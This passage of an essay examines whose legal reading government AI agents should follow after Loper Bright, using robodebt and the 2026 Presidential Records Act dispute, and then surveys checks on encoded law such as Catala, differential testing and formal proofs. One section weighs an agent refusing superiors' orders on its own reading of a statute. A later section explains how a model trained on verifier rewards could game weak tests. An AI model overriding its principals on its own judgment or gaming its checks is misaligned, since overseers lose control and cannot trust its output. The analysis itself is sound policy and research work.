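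### Agencies after *Loper Bright*

The agency that runs a programme knows it best. Its staff have seen how employers report wages and which questions confuse people, while judges see only a handful of disputes.

Until *Loper Bright* ended the *Chevron* framework in 2024, an AI system predicting how a court would read an ambiguous statute mainly had to ask whether the agency's reading was reasonable. It now has to ask which reading the judge would think best. Suppose lawyers think there is a 90 percent chance that a judge would find the agency's definition of "earned" reasonable, and a 40 percent chance that she would find it the best one. The system would have applied the agency's definition in 2023 and rejected it in 2025, although neither the statute nor the definition had changed.

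Agency interpretations still matter in many programmes. In *Loper Bright* the Supreme Court recognised that when a statute gives an agency discretion, judges must respect that choice by Congress. If a benefit statute told the agency to define "earned" by regulation, an AI agent should use the regulation unless a court sets it aside. The Court added that an agency's reading may still deserve respect, especially if the agency adopted it when the statute was new and has kept to it since. It also left in place earlier judgments that had upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron*. An AI agent would therefore need to know whether each definition came from a power Congress delegated, an old judgment, or an agency manual.

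Section 7 applies to agencies, including regulators that Congress set up to work at some distance from the President, so an agency's reading of the law may turn out to be the Attorney General's.

Australian courts never adopted the *Chevron* doctrine. In 2000 the High Court declined to follow it in a planning case from Enfield, South Australia, and kept questions of law for judges. That did not protect the recipients of robodebt letters. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled several times that averaging income could not by itself prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish these rulings, and each settled only the case before it. The department kept averaging other people's incomes and did not appeal, so no court had to consider the question.

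An agent that followed the department's interpretation of the law would have sent the letters. One that predicted how courts would rule might have refused, but only if the department had given it Carney's rulings, which outsiders could not read. When an agency loses in tribunal rulings that the public cannot read, it knows more about its legal position than the public does. If its agent had to predict how courts would rule, the agency would have a motive to withhold those rulings from the agent.

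### Congress

The legislature that wrote a statute seems a natural source for its interpretation, and members of Congress have made their views on the Records Act clear. A letter to the Office of Legal Counsel on the website of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026) objects that interpreting the law is a job for judges and that the opinion undermines Congress's authority. Lawmakers also filed a brief in the appeal, as did national security veterans and former national archivists, according to American Oversight's *Lawmakers, National Security Veterans, and Former U.S. Archivists Urge Appeals Court* (2026).

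None of this legally binds an agent. Congress makes law when both chambers pass a bill and the President signs it or they override his veto. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that a single chamber can't bypass this process. A letter from some senators shows what those senators think, but others may disagree or say nothing. Point of Order's *OLC's Attack on the Presidential Records Act* (2026) contrasts the muted reaction in 2026 with the critical hearings and bipartisan bill prompted by George W. Bush's much smaller changes to how the executive branch applied the Act. An agent that judged the meaning of the 1978 statute by how much Congress complained would wrongly conclude that the meaning had changed.

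Congress can do more if it acts early and specifies in the statute who decides what. The Records Act does this for disposal. A sitting president who wants to destroy a record must first judge that it no longer has administrative, historical, informational or evidentiary value, and then get the written views of the Archivist, who heads the National Archives. If the Archivist thinks that Congress may take a special interest, he must notify it, and the President must wait at least 60 days. After that, the President may destroy the record even if others object. A records agent could apply nearly all of this without a theory of interpretation, since it would only have to check that the Archivist's written views are on file and that 60 days have passed where required.

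### The model's own reading

The argument for giving a language model's reading of a statute some weight, though not the final say, is that every other interpreter may fail at once. If the President, his lawyers and the agency all approve an illegal payment cut, and none of the people affected can afford to sue, the only safeguard left is for the official or AI agent processing the cut to refuse.

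The objection to letting a model act on its own reading of the law is that nobody elected the model or the company that trained it. A clerk who refuses an order on a mistaken view of the law delays a few cases, but a model that many agencies use could stop a lawful policy across the whole government. Models also give conflicting answers, as the nine encodings of EU law did on police use of biometric data, so the choice of vendor could decide whether a policy goes ahead.

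One possible compromise comes from military law. A soldier must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, but otherwise obeys and leaves doubtful questions to others. Similarly, an agent could follow its superiors' reading of a statute unless it is plainly illegal, in which case the agent would stop and refer the matter to a person, without taking any action of its own. This rule would have caught robodebt's arithmetic. It works less well once a lawyer has written a memorandum defending the reading. The Records Act plainly requires the White House to preserve records, but an agent could not easily call a violation manifest after a lawyer has argued for 52 pages that the Act is void.

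### A records agent in April and in June 2026

In *American Historical Association v. Trump* (2026), Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia describes guidance on keeping records that White House Counsel David Warrington sent staff the day after the opinion came out. The guidance resembled the Act in most respects. Staff were to keep work-related material in any form and could not permanently delete email. But they were to preserve text messages only when the messages were the sole record of a decision or government action, or held information not available elsewhere.

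Suppose the White House uses an AI agent to manage these records. On 10 April an aide asks it to delete a thread of texts about a tariff decision, because a memo already records the decision and the reasons for it. The guidance permits this, but under the Act the thread is probably a presidential record, which an aide has no power to destroy on her own.

Historians and watchdog groups had already sued by then, and two more organisations joined them later in April. On 20 May Bates, a George W. Bush appointee, granted a preliminary injunction. He found the Act likely constitutional under both the Property Clause and Congress's power to pass laws necessary and proper for carrying out the government's functions. The order took effect on 26 May, and the aide makes the same request on 1 June.

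| Whose reading the agent uses | 10 April | 1 June |
|---|---|---|
| Courts, by prediction | Keeps the thread | Keeps it |
| President and Attorney General | Deletes it | Deletes it, unless they have told it to obey the injunction |
| Office of Legal Counsel | Deletes it | Deletes it, unless the office has advised on the injunction |
| National Archives | Probably deletes it, since custom ties the Archives to the office's opinion | The same |
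| Congress | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| The model itself | Probably keeps it, though copies may differ | Keeps it, if someone has told it about the injunction |

The June column shows that it is a mistake to give an agent a single setting for legal authority. A government may still believe a judge is wrong, and say so on appeal, but its staff have to obey his order. An agent with one setting treats the injunction as one more opinion to rank, and an aide who relied on the agent could be held in contempt of court. So an agent needs two settings, one for whose interpretation to use and another for whose orders to obey. The second should be the same in every row of the table.

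In April, there was some basis for predicting how the courts would rule. In 1977 the Supreme Court had upheld a narrower law that took control of Richard Nixon's papers. The Office of Legal Counsel argued that the 1977 case was different and, as a fallback, that the Court had decided it wrongly. A district judge can accept the first argument but has no power to act on the second, so an agent predicting a trial court's ruling could have ignored the second. Predicting the Supreme Court of 2026 would be harder.

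The appeal is still open. On 16 October 2026 three judges of the appeals court in Washington heard argument. They pressed the government's lawyer to say where the President's authority over his own work documents ends, according to *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* (Foretek, 2026). *Appeals court questions Trump push to own presidential records* (Hallas, 2026) also reported sceptical questioning. Neither reported a ruling, and the losing side may go to the Supreme Court.

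If the Supreme Court eventually strikes down the Act, an agent that kept the texts will have done little lasting damage, because the President can then dispose of them. The government's lawyers argue that keeping everything burdens the White House now and discourages advisers from speaking frankly, as KJZZ's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026) reports. But nobody can restore the texts that staff deleted in the 54 days after the new guidance, before the injunction took effect. Shaub puts the staff covered by the Act at more than 842. If each sent 20 work texts a day, they would have sent about 900,000 in that period.

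This is a good reason for a records agent to keep records it is unsure about. It doesn't apply to benefits, where withholding a doubtful payment may leave someone unable to pay the rent, and making the payment may leave them with a debt they can't repay.

### The President's own notes

Bates's injunction does not cover the President, the Vice President, the Justice Department or the National Archives, according to IBTimes UK's *Is the Presidential Records Act Unconstitutional?*, partly because courts generally may not enjoin a president in his official duties. But once the President sends a record to his staff, the staff must preserve it.

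Suppose the President writes a note about the tariff decision, shows it to nobody, and tells the agent to delete it. No court will order him to keep it, but Bates also wrote that the President must carry out the duties the Act imposes. An agent that predicts whether a court would stop the deletion will delete the note, while one that predicts whether a court would find the deletion legal will refuse. If officials adopt court prediction without specifying which question the agent should answer, whoever writes the prompt decides what happens to the note.

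The same case contains some open texture. When Congress passed the Act in 1978, a president who dictated a note did so to a member of staff. If a president now types the note to an AI agent that White House staff maintain, on a system whose logs they can read, it is unclear whether he has sent it to his staff. Bates did not have to decide that question.

### Whether Congress could require law-following agents

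O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether a statute requiring government AI agents to follow the law would intrude on the President's authority to interpret the law. If Congress told agencies to buy only AI agents that follow predicted court rulings, the President could still hold his own view of a statute, but the agents would not carry out instructions that conflicted with those predictions.

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion on the Records Act relies on the principle that a statute is not "necessary and proper" if it burdens the exercise of executive power rather than facilitating it. Shaub observes that the Justice Department's brief in the Records Act case cites nothing for this principle except the opinion. If the courts accepted the principle, a mandate for law-following agents would be at risk, because its purpose is to make some presidential instructions harder to carry out.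 Bates's view, that Congress may structure the internal workings of the executive branch, leaves much more room for such a mandate.

Even on the office's reasoning, the answer could depend on where the agent works. The office stressed that Congress neither created the presidency nor can abolish it, unlike agencies that exist by statute. Because Congress created the Social Security Administration, a mandate for agents that decide disability claims would be easier to defend than one for agents in the White House, and the disability claims affect far more people. A supporter of presidential control could answer that section 7 makes no such distinction, and that a president who may overrule any human official in an agency, but not the software that does most of its work, controls very little of the agency.

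### One judge and every agent

O'Keefe and colleagues also leave open whether a single district judge could redirect every government AI agent at once. Human officials learn of a ruling slowly, through memos and training, and apply it unevenly. With software, the change could reach every office in an afternoon.

The law already limits what one judge can order. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that injunctions should generally go no further than needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief, though class actions can still cover large groups. This limit has little effect in a records case, since staff can't preserve a document for only one historian. It matters a great deal in a benefits case, because a judge can restore one woman's payments without changing anyone else's.

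Agents that act on predictions of court rulings could undo that limit. Suppose agents across the country apply the agency's reading of "earned" as long as they think a court would more likely than not agree, and they put the chance at 55 percent. A judge in Ohio then rejects the reading in one claimant's case. The agents lower their estimate to 45 percent, and the next morning they apply the opposite reading to everyone, though the judge did not order this. If a judge in Oregon upholds the agency's reading a week later, the agents may all switch back.

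An agency could keep its AI agents consistent by having them change a reading only after an appeals court rules, and only in that court's region, much as the Social Security Administration does with its human staff. Until then, claimants who would win in court would keep losing at the agency. Or the agents could keep applying the agency's reading after the Ohio ruling but tell each affected claimant that a judge has rejected it and how to appeal. This would cost the agency almost nothing beyond the appeals, and it would give claimants information that other recipients of robodebt letters never got from Carney's tribunal rulings.

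## Open source and formal verification as checks on the encoder

A claimant can dispute an agency's reading of "earned" only if somebody can find out what that reading is. When the reading is inside a program, the agency can publish the code for a lawyer to read beside the statute. Engineers can test the program against a second one or prove properties of it, and researchers can compare its answers with records of what happened. Each check catches some errors and misses others.

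### Publishing the code

France's tax administration calculates income tax with a program written in its own language, M, whose compiler (the software that turns M into something a computer can run) dates from 1990. According to Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko's *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*, the program is getting harder to maintain and relies on workarounds to handle recent tax changes. *Catala* reports that the program has 80,000 lines of M and 6,000 lines of C. The M code is public, but Merigoux and colleagues had to reverse-engineer the system to reproduce its calculations. According to *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, their new compiler then gave the expected answer in all 476 usable cases from the administration's private tests for 2018.

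With that compiler, outsiders can calculate a household's tax, check a bill or try out an amendment. The match with the private tests shows that the program produces the results the administration's lawyers expected, but not that those results are correct.

Published code also lets outsiders see risky programming practices. Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux (2024), in *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law*, point out that M stores a date as a single number, with the day first. The number for 31 January 2026 is 31012026 and the number for 1 March 2026 is 1032026, so a programmer who compared the two would put January after March. The tax program may not make this mistake, but a reader now knows to look for it. The French unemployment agency's release leaves out the custom library that does the date calculations, so a reader can't see how the program counts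 a deadline.

The best evidence for publishing the code comes from OpenFisca, the open platform for tax and benefit rules. When the Catala team had finished its program for French family benefits, it compared the results with the official online simulator and found no differences. But the simulator didn't cover children in the care of social services, so the team read the OpenFisca code behind it and noticed a missing exception for single-child families in overseas territories. The bug was corrected after the team reported it. *Closing the Loop* places the bug in the benefit fund's production software, but *Catala* places it in OpenFisca. The difference matters because a bug in OpenFisca does not show that the fund underpaid any family.

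*Tax reform as a constrained optimization problem* (2025) still counts OpenFisca among the platforms for encoding statutes, but open-source services can disappear for reasons unrelated to their code. Digital Government Hub's *Project Snapshot* (2022) describes Mes Aides, an open-source French simulator launched in 2014 to help people find benefits they weren't claiming. The government merged it into a broader platform in 2020, after internal disputes over authority.

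The US Internal Revenue Service published most of the code for Direct File, its free online filing service, in 2025, leaving out parts it considered sensitive. It did not offer the service for the 2026 filing season. Anyone can still study how its staff turned tax rules into questions, but the agency has little reason to correct errors that readers find, because the service no longer handles new returns.

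### Reading the code beside the statute

The Catala team interviewed programmers and lawyers at a large French administration about how they build these systems. In theory, lawyers write a long specification in ordinary French, and programmers turn it into code, often without looking at the statute again. In practice, the specification is ambiguous, and the programmers spend hours on the phone with the lawyers. The lawyers also write as many test cases as the budget allows.

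Catala's designers wanted lawyers and programmers to work on one document, in which each paragraph of the law is followed directly by its code. A programmer writes the code with a lawyer present. The language uses default logic, a relative of defeasible logic in which a base case holds unless an exception applies. *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) illustrates this with an invented income tax. The rate is 20 percent, but households earning up to $10,000 pay 10 percent and households with three or more children pay 15 percent.

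| Household | Exceptions that apply | Catala's result |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000, no children | None | 20% |
| $8,000, no children | Low income | 10% |
| $50,000, three children | Large family | 15% |
| $8,000, three children | Both | Stops with a conflict error |

In an ordinary programming language, a programmer would probably write the exceptions as a chain of conditions, and the last household would get whichever rate came first in the chain, without anyone having decided that it should. Catala stops with an error instead, as it does when no rule covers a case. To resolve the conflict, the encoder has to state which exception takes priority, and a lawyer sitting next to her will want to know the legal authority for that choice.

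The team tried the method on section 121 of the US tax code, which lets people who sell their main home exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from their income. They must have owned and used the home for two years out of the previous five. Encoding the rule raised two questions. The first was how long a year is, since the programming language had no built-in definition. A regulation sets it at 365 days. The second was whether the two periods must overlap, and they don't. Someone who rented a house for two years, then bought it, moved out and sold it two years later would meet both conditions without ever living there as its owner. Four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers covered about 15 percent of the section.

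It is less clear whether a lawyer can catch a programmer's mistake this way. The team gave part of the section 121 code to 18 French law graduate students who had never programmed, and planted a bug in it by reversing a "less than or equal" sign. The students read the code for ten minutes, answered questions, and answered them again after a 15-minute discussion with the team. Seven then said they could certify that the code matched the law exactly, but only two of those seven had spotted the bug.

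The team found this very encouraging, given that the students had had a two-hour introduction and were reading foreign tax law. But five of the seven readers willing to certify the code had missed an error that reversed a condition. Specialists would probably do better, though the study didn't include any. Paired reading seems to work best when the lawyer is working out what the statute requires, and worst for proofreading symbols.

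### Running two programs on the same cases

Anyone who tests a tax program by hand has to work out the right answer first. *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models* (2025) calls this slow, expensive and error-prone even for a single decision. Differential testing avoids the problem by running two independently written programs on the same cases, so that engineers look only at those where the answers differ.

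In the United States, the usual benchmark is TAXSIM, a calculator that economists have used since the 1990s. PolicyEngine, a newer open-source platform, encodes American tax rules by hand for several years, and its maintainers check them against TAXSIM for the tax years 2021 to 2025. These comparisons should be good at catching a program that nobody has updated. When *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* applied the previous year's law to invented American taxpayers, the tax changed by at least 1 percent on half of the returns.

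When two programs give different results, somebody still has to find out which one is wrong. TAXSIM only approximates the way the personal exemption shrinks as income rises. Suppose a statute cuts a $4,000 allowance by 2 percent for every $2,500, or part of $2,500, of income above a threshold. A taxpayer who is $1,000 over the threshold loses $80. A calculator that smooths out the steps takes off $32, so a program that followed the statute exactly would look wrong by comparison. This problem arose in the same study, where rules written by language models followed the American statute more closely than TAXSIM did.

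Agreement proves little if both teams learned the law from the same official instructions.

Metamorphic testing can reveal some errors without a second program. Engineers compare the same program's answers for two people who differ in one fact. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025) gives the example of two taxpayers who are identical except that one is blind. The program should assign the blind taxpayer the lower tax, and engineers can check this without knowing either exact figure. Researchers used such comparisons to show that one open-source tax program did not reflect new legislation.

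Comparing only two cases can be too weak a test. A program that wrongly charged everyone a flat 20 percent would still meet the requirement that tax never falls as income rises. If the lowest bracket is taxed at 10 percent, engineers can compare several incomes within it and check that each extra $1,000 adds $100 in tax, a test the flat-rate program would fail. But these requirements are also interpretations of the law. An American on low wages who receives the earned income credit can owe less as her earnings rise, because the credit grows with them at first. An engineer who required that tax never fall as income rises would report a bug in correct code.

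### Generating the awkward cases

Goutagny and colleagues built a tool that looks for cases nobody thought to test. It runs a Catala program on an ordinary household and records every condition that determined its path through the code. Then it reverses one of those conditions, uses a solver to find a household that meets the changed conditions, and runs the program again. With the invented income tax, it might start with a family that earns $50,000 and has no children, move to one with three children, and then to a poor family with three children, where the program stops with a conflict.

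They ran it on the rules for French housing benefit in rented homes. In six hours and 37 minutes it produced 186,390 test cases. To see what the tool would catch, they also planted 20 faults in the program by deleting exceptions, duplicating them or reversing conditions. The tool found all 20, in an average of about half a second each.

All the planted faults caused a gap or a conflict, which makes a Catala program stop. A wrong reading that always returned an amount would not have stopped it. To find that kind of mistake, a lawyer would have to work out the correct benefit for each test case, which would take more than 15,000 hours at five minutes a case. Goutagny and colleagues tried to make this easier by having the tool prefer round sums of money, which are simpler to calculate with by hand.

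The tool also found one real conflict. Some rules cover people who share a flat and others cover people who rent a single bedroom, and the program could not determine which applied to somebody who shares a bedroom with roommates. Merigoux had already noticed this problem himself while writing the code and had asked the administrations concerned, but they thought the case unlikely and offered no interpretation.

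### What a proof establishes

Formal verification goes further than testing, because a proof covers every possible input. But the proof shows only that a program meets a specification, which a person has to write.

The main theorem about Catala is that when the core of a program reaches a value, the compiler's translation of it into a more ordinary language reaches the corresponding value. The Catala team's proof took one person a month and 3,500 lines in F*, a language in which a computer checks each step. While working on the proof, the team found that the theorem was false in its usual form and had to reformulate it. The proof leaves out some features of Catala, and the working compiler does not run the proved code. The team compared the compiler's translation side by side with the proved one, at about 100 lines each.

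The theorem proves that this step of the compiler preserves the meaning of code a lawyer has approved. It relates two programming languages, so it would hold even if the lawyer had misread the statute.

Section 121 allows a surviving spouse to exclude up to $500,000 of gain instead of $250,000 if she sells the home no later than two years after the death. If her husband died on 29 February 2004, the deadline is unclear because 2006 has no 29 February. Monat and colleagues report that Java's date library gives 28 February 2006 and a common Unix tool gives 1 March. A widow who sold on 1 March would therefore miss Java's deadline but meet the Unix tool's, with up to $250,000 of taxable gain at stake.

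"Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statutory Ambiguities for the Law" proves that, under its own rules for adding months and years, somebody who starts earlier never gets a later deadline. The library Catala used before could break this rule. In a non-leap year, it gave 3 March as the date one month after 31 January, but 1 March as the date one month after 1 February. The paper also presents an analyser that reports when a result may depend on how a program rounds such dates, and it flagged several places in the housing benefit code.

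The analyser can't determine which rounding is right. French civil procedure rounds deadlines down, but other areas of law use other conventions or none. In housing benefit, the ambiguity affects age limits for people born on 29 February. Monat and colleagues chose to round up and tried to contact the agencies for a ruling. They thought it would be better to calculate both ways and give the claimant the more favourable result, which fits a general principle of French social security law. Without verification, a programmer would have made this choice by accident instead of referring it to somebody with authority.

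The invented weekly benefit shows where this stops. The statute counts what a claimant earned "in that week", but suppose the encoder averages, and writes this specification:

```
for any wages A and B in the two weeks of a fortnight,
    earnings counted in each week = (A + B) / 2
```

Suppose a specification averages a claimant's wages over two periods, although the statute forbids averaging. An engineer can prove that the program meets this specification for every pair of wages, without a crash or a rounding error. The proof is still valid because it checks the program only against the specification, not the statute. A claimant who earned $800 in the first period and nothing in the second still loses the $100 she is owed.

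A better specification would catch the error. An engineer could ask a solver whether any wages break the following properties:

| Property | Week by week | Averaged | Week by week, no floor at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment is negative | Holds | Holds | Fails at $800 |
| No weekly payment exceeds $100 | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| One week's wages don't affect the other week's payment | Holds | Fails | Holds |

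Under averaging, a claimant with no wages in week one gets $100 for that week if she also has none in week two, and nothing if she earns $800 in week two. The solver would find such a case quickly. But only somebody who had already read "in that week" correctly would think to write the third property. Whoever writes the specification therefore takes on part of the encoder's power, and proof is most useful when that person is someone other than the encoder, perhaps a lawyer who represents claimants.

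### Verified law as a training signal

*Closing the Loop*, by Armin Heydari and Torben Leowald, proposes using such checks to train AI models. A language model would translate a statute into an extended version of Catala. A small separate program, the kernel, would check the translation for type errors, gaps, conflicts and broken assertions, and the model would learn from the results. In outline, a translation earns full marks if it is well formed and passes its tests, part marks if it is well formed but breaks an assertion, and nothing otherwise. The same method has produced striking results in mathematics, because a proof checker can reliably determine whether a model has found a proof.

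Heydari and Leowald know that law differs from mathematics here, and they offer two levels of guarantee. For questions such as deadlines and tax sums, they promise that the result is provably correct, given the formalised rules. For open-textured questions, they promise only that the argument has the right structure. One example is whether an activity affects interstate commerce enough for the US Congress to regulate it, which they break into five factors. The model must mark each factor as supporting, opposing or neutral and give a reason. The kernel checks that the model has addressed every factor in order, but not whether, say, growing marijuana at home is "economic in nature".

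This division is honest, and a missing factor is a real defect in a legal argument, but the structure is itself an interpretation. In their version, if the activity isn't economic, no other factor can rescue the law. In *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the Supreme Court said it did not need to adopt a categorical rule against adding up the effects of noneconomic activity. The kernel would enforce a rule close to the one the Court left open.

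They also expect open texture to shrink as courts decide more cases. If a court has held that a moped is a vehicle because it is fast enough to endanger pedestrians, although people ride it for fun, a later court must treat an equally dangerous motorised scooter the same way. An ambulance raises a reason that no earlier case weighed, so the next court is free to decide either way. This is a fair account of precedent, but it helps an encoder least in benefit law, where few doubtful cases reach a judge.

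Heydari and Leowald's boldest claim is that a model cannot game the reward, because a program earns a reward only if the kernel certifies it. But the averaging program can earn full marks if the tests come from a commentary in which every worked example has steady wages. A claimant who earns $300 in both weeks gets $50 a week whether the program averages or not, so the program passes, and training makes the model more likely to average again. Heydari and Leowald concede the general problem, which they call the specification gap. They propose to narrow it with more tests, with expert review of code printed beside the statute, and by translating each program back into ordinary language to compare it with the source. That last comparison might well catch averaging, but it relies on a judgment about meaning rather than a proof. They have not yet tested the design against other legal AI.

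### Comparing the program with outside records

Another way to narrow the gap is to test the program against answers that the encoder had no part in writing. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, a November 2026 study by Jinhyung Bae, does this for a rule in Korean law that determines whether a company counts as a small or medium enterprise. The status brings tax, procurement and financing benefits, and listed companies state in every annual report whether they have it. Bae collected 10,901 of these statements from 1,677 companies for the financial years 2015 to 2023, wrote the rule as a program, and compared the program's results with the statements.

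The program's results matched the companies' statements 89.1 percent of the time. Its most instructive errors came from omitting a transitional clause outside the main text of the law. Korea replaced its size limits in 2015, and the clause let companies that had qualified under the old limits keep their status until 31 March 2018. For 2015 to 2017, the program matched 83 to 86 percent of the statements without the clause and 89 to 90 percent with it. A lawyer who proofread the code only against the main statute, however carefully, would not have found the omission.

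The records also bore on how to interpret the clause, which says that companies it protects "shall not be deemed" small under the ordinary three-year grace period for companies that outgrow the limits. This could mean that a company gets no grace period while the clause protects it, or that it never gets one. The two readings give different answers for 189 of the statements. Of these, 130 fit the stricter reading, which Bae had chosen, and 59 fit the other. A practising lawyer who reviewed the question also favoured the stricter reading, but no court or ministry has decided the question.

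Companies don't make law through their annual reports, and Bae doesn't claim that they do. The 130 still deserve some weight, because a company gives up benefits by saying it is no longer small. Most of the 59 had just repeated the previous year's sentence. However, the count is fragile, because it was close to even until an audit corrected errors in how Bae's software had read the older reports.

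A high score can also hide a mistake. When Bae applied the 2025 size limits to earlier years, which is plainly wrong, the size test's agreement with the companies rose slightly, from 85.3 to 85.8 percent. Many disagreements also have nothing to do with reading the law. In a sample of 60, about a third pointed to rules on corporate groups that the program leaves out, and about a quarter to grace periods that began before the data.

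Bae then had four language models write the rule from different selections of legal text, and found that no selection was better across all four. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Bae's method of choosing provisions beat a fixed list by 2.1 percentage points when Bae's program was the answer key, but by only 0.6 points when the companies' statements were. Part of that drop is expected, since a program that repeats Bae's mistakes scores well against Bae's program and badly against any other answer key.

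The study's comparison case is from Germany, where hospitals may perform certain operations only if they expect to do a minimum number, but insurers judge whether there are "justified substantial doubts" about a hospital's forecast. Over four years, the share of hospitals below the threshold that could keep performing the operations rose from 34 to 64 percent. A program that tests only the threshold could not reproduce those decisions, and the records give some idea of how much outcomes in the penumbra depended on the vague phrase.

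Records only help if they come from outside the system under test. Robodebt's own files would have matched its averaging code perfectly.

### From finding an error to correcting it

All these checks apply to one copy of the code, and the agency may be running another. Outsiders can test for this by collecting letters from claimants and recalculating each payment with the published program. This would be easier if every letter listed the program's version and the facts it used, which would cost an agency very little.

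Few people can check an encoding. Merigoux (2022) reports that the French housing benefit rules and their Catala code together fill 285 pages. That version is designed for lawyers to read, whereas the benefit fund's own program is in COBOL. In practice, most claimants would depend on a handful of researchers and advice charities, who would have time to check only some benefits.

Finding an error also doesn't give anyone the power to correct it. The overseas families got their exception in OpenFisca because its code was open and the people in charge of it accepted the report. The person who shares a bedroom got no answer, although a programmer and a machine had found the problem. The people who objected to robodebt didn't need its source code to find the error, but the department kept averaging incomes even after Terry Carney's tribunal rulings.

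A legislature could strengthen these checks by requiring agencies to respond to reported problems. If someone reports a case in which the published code stops, or returns an amount that no provision supports, the agency would have to publish its reading of the law and its reasons within, say, three months. People who share bedrooms in France would then know how the agency applies the law to them, and anyone who disagreed would have a published reading to challenge in court.
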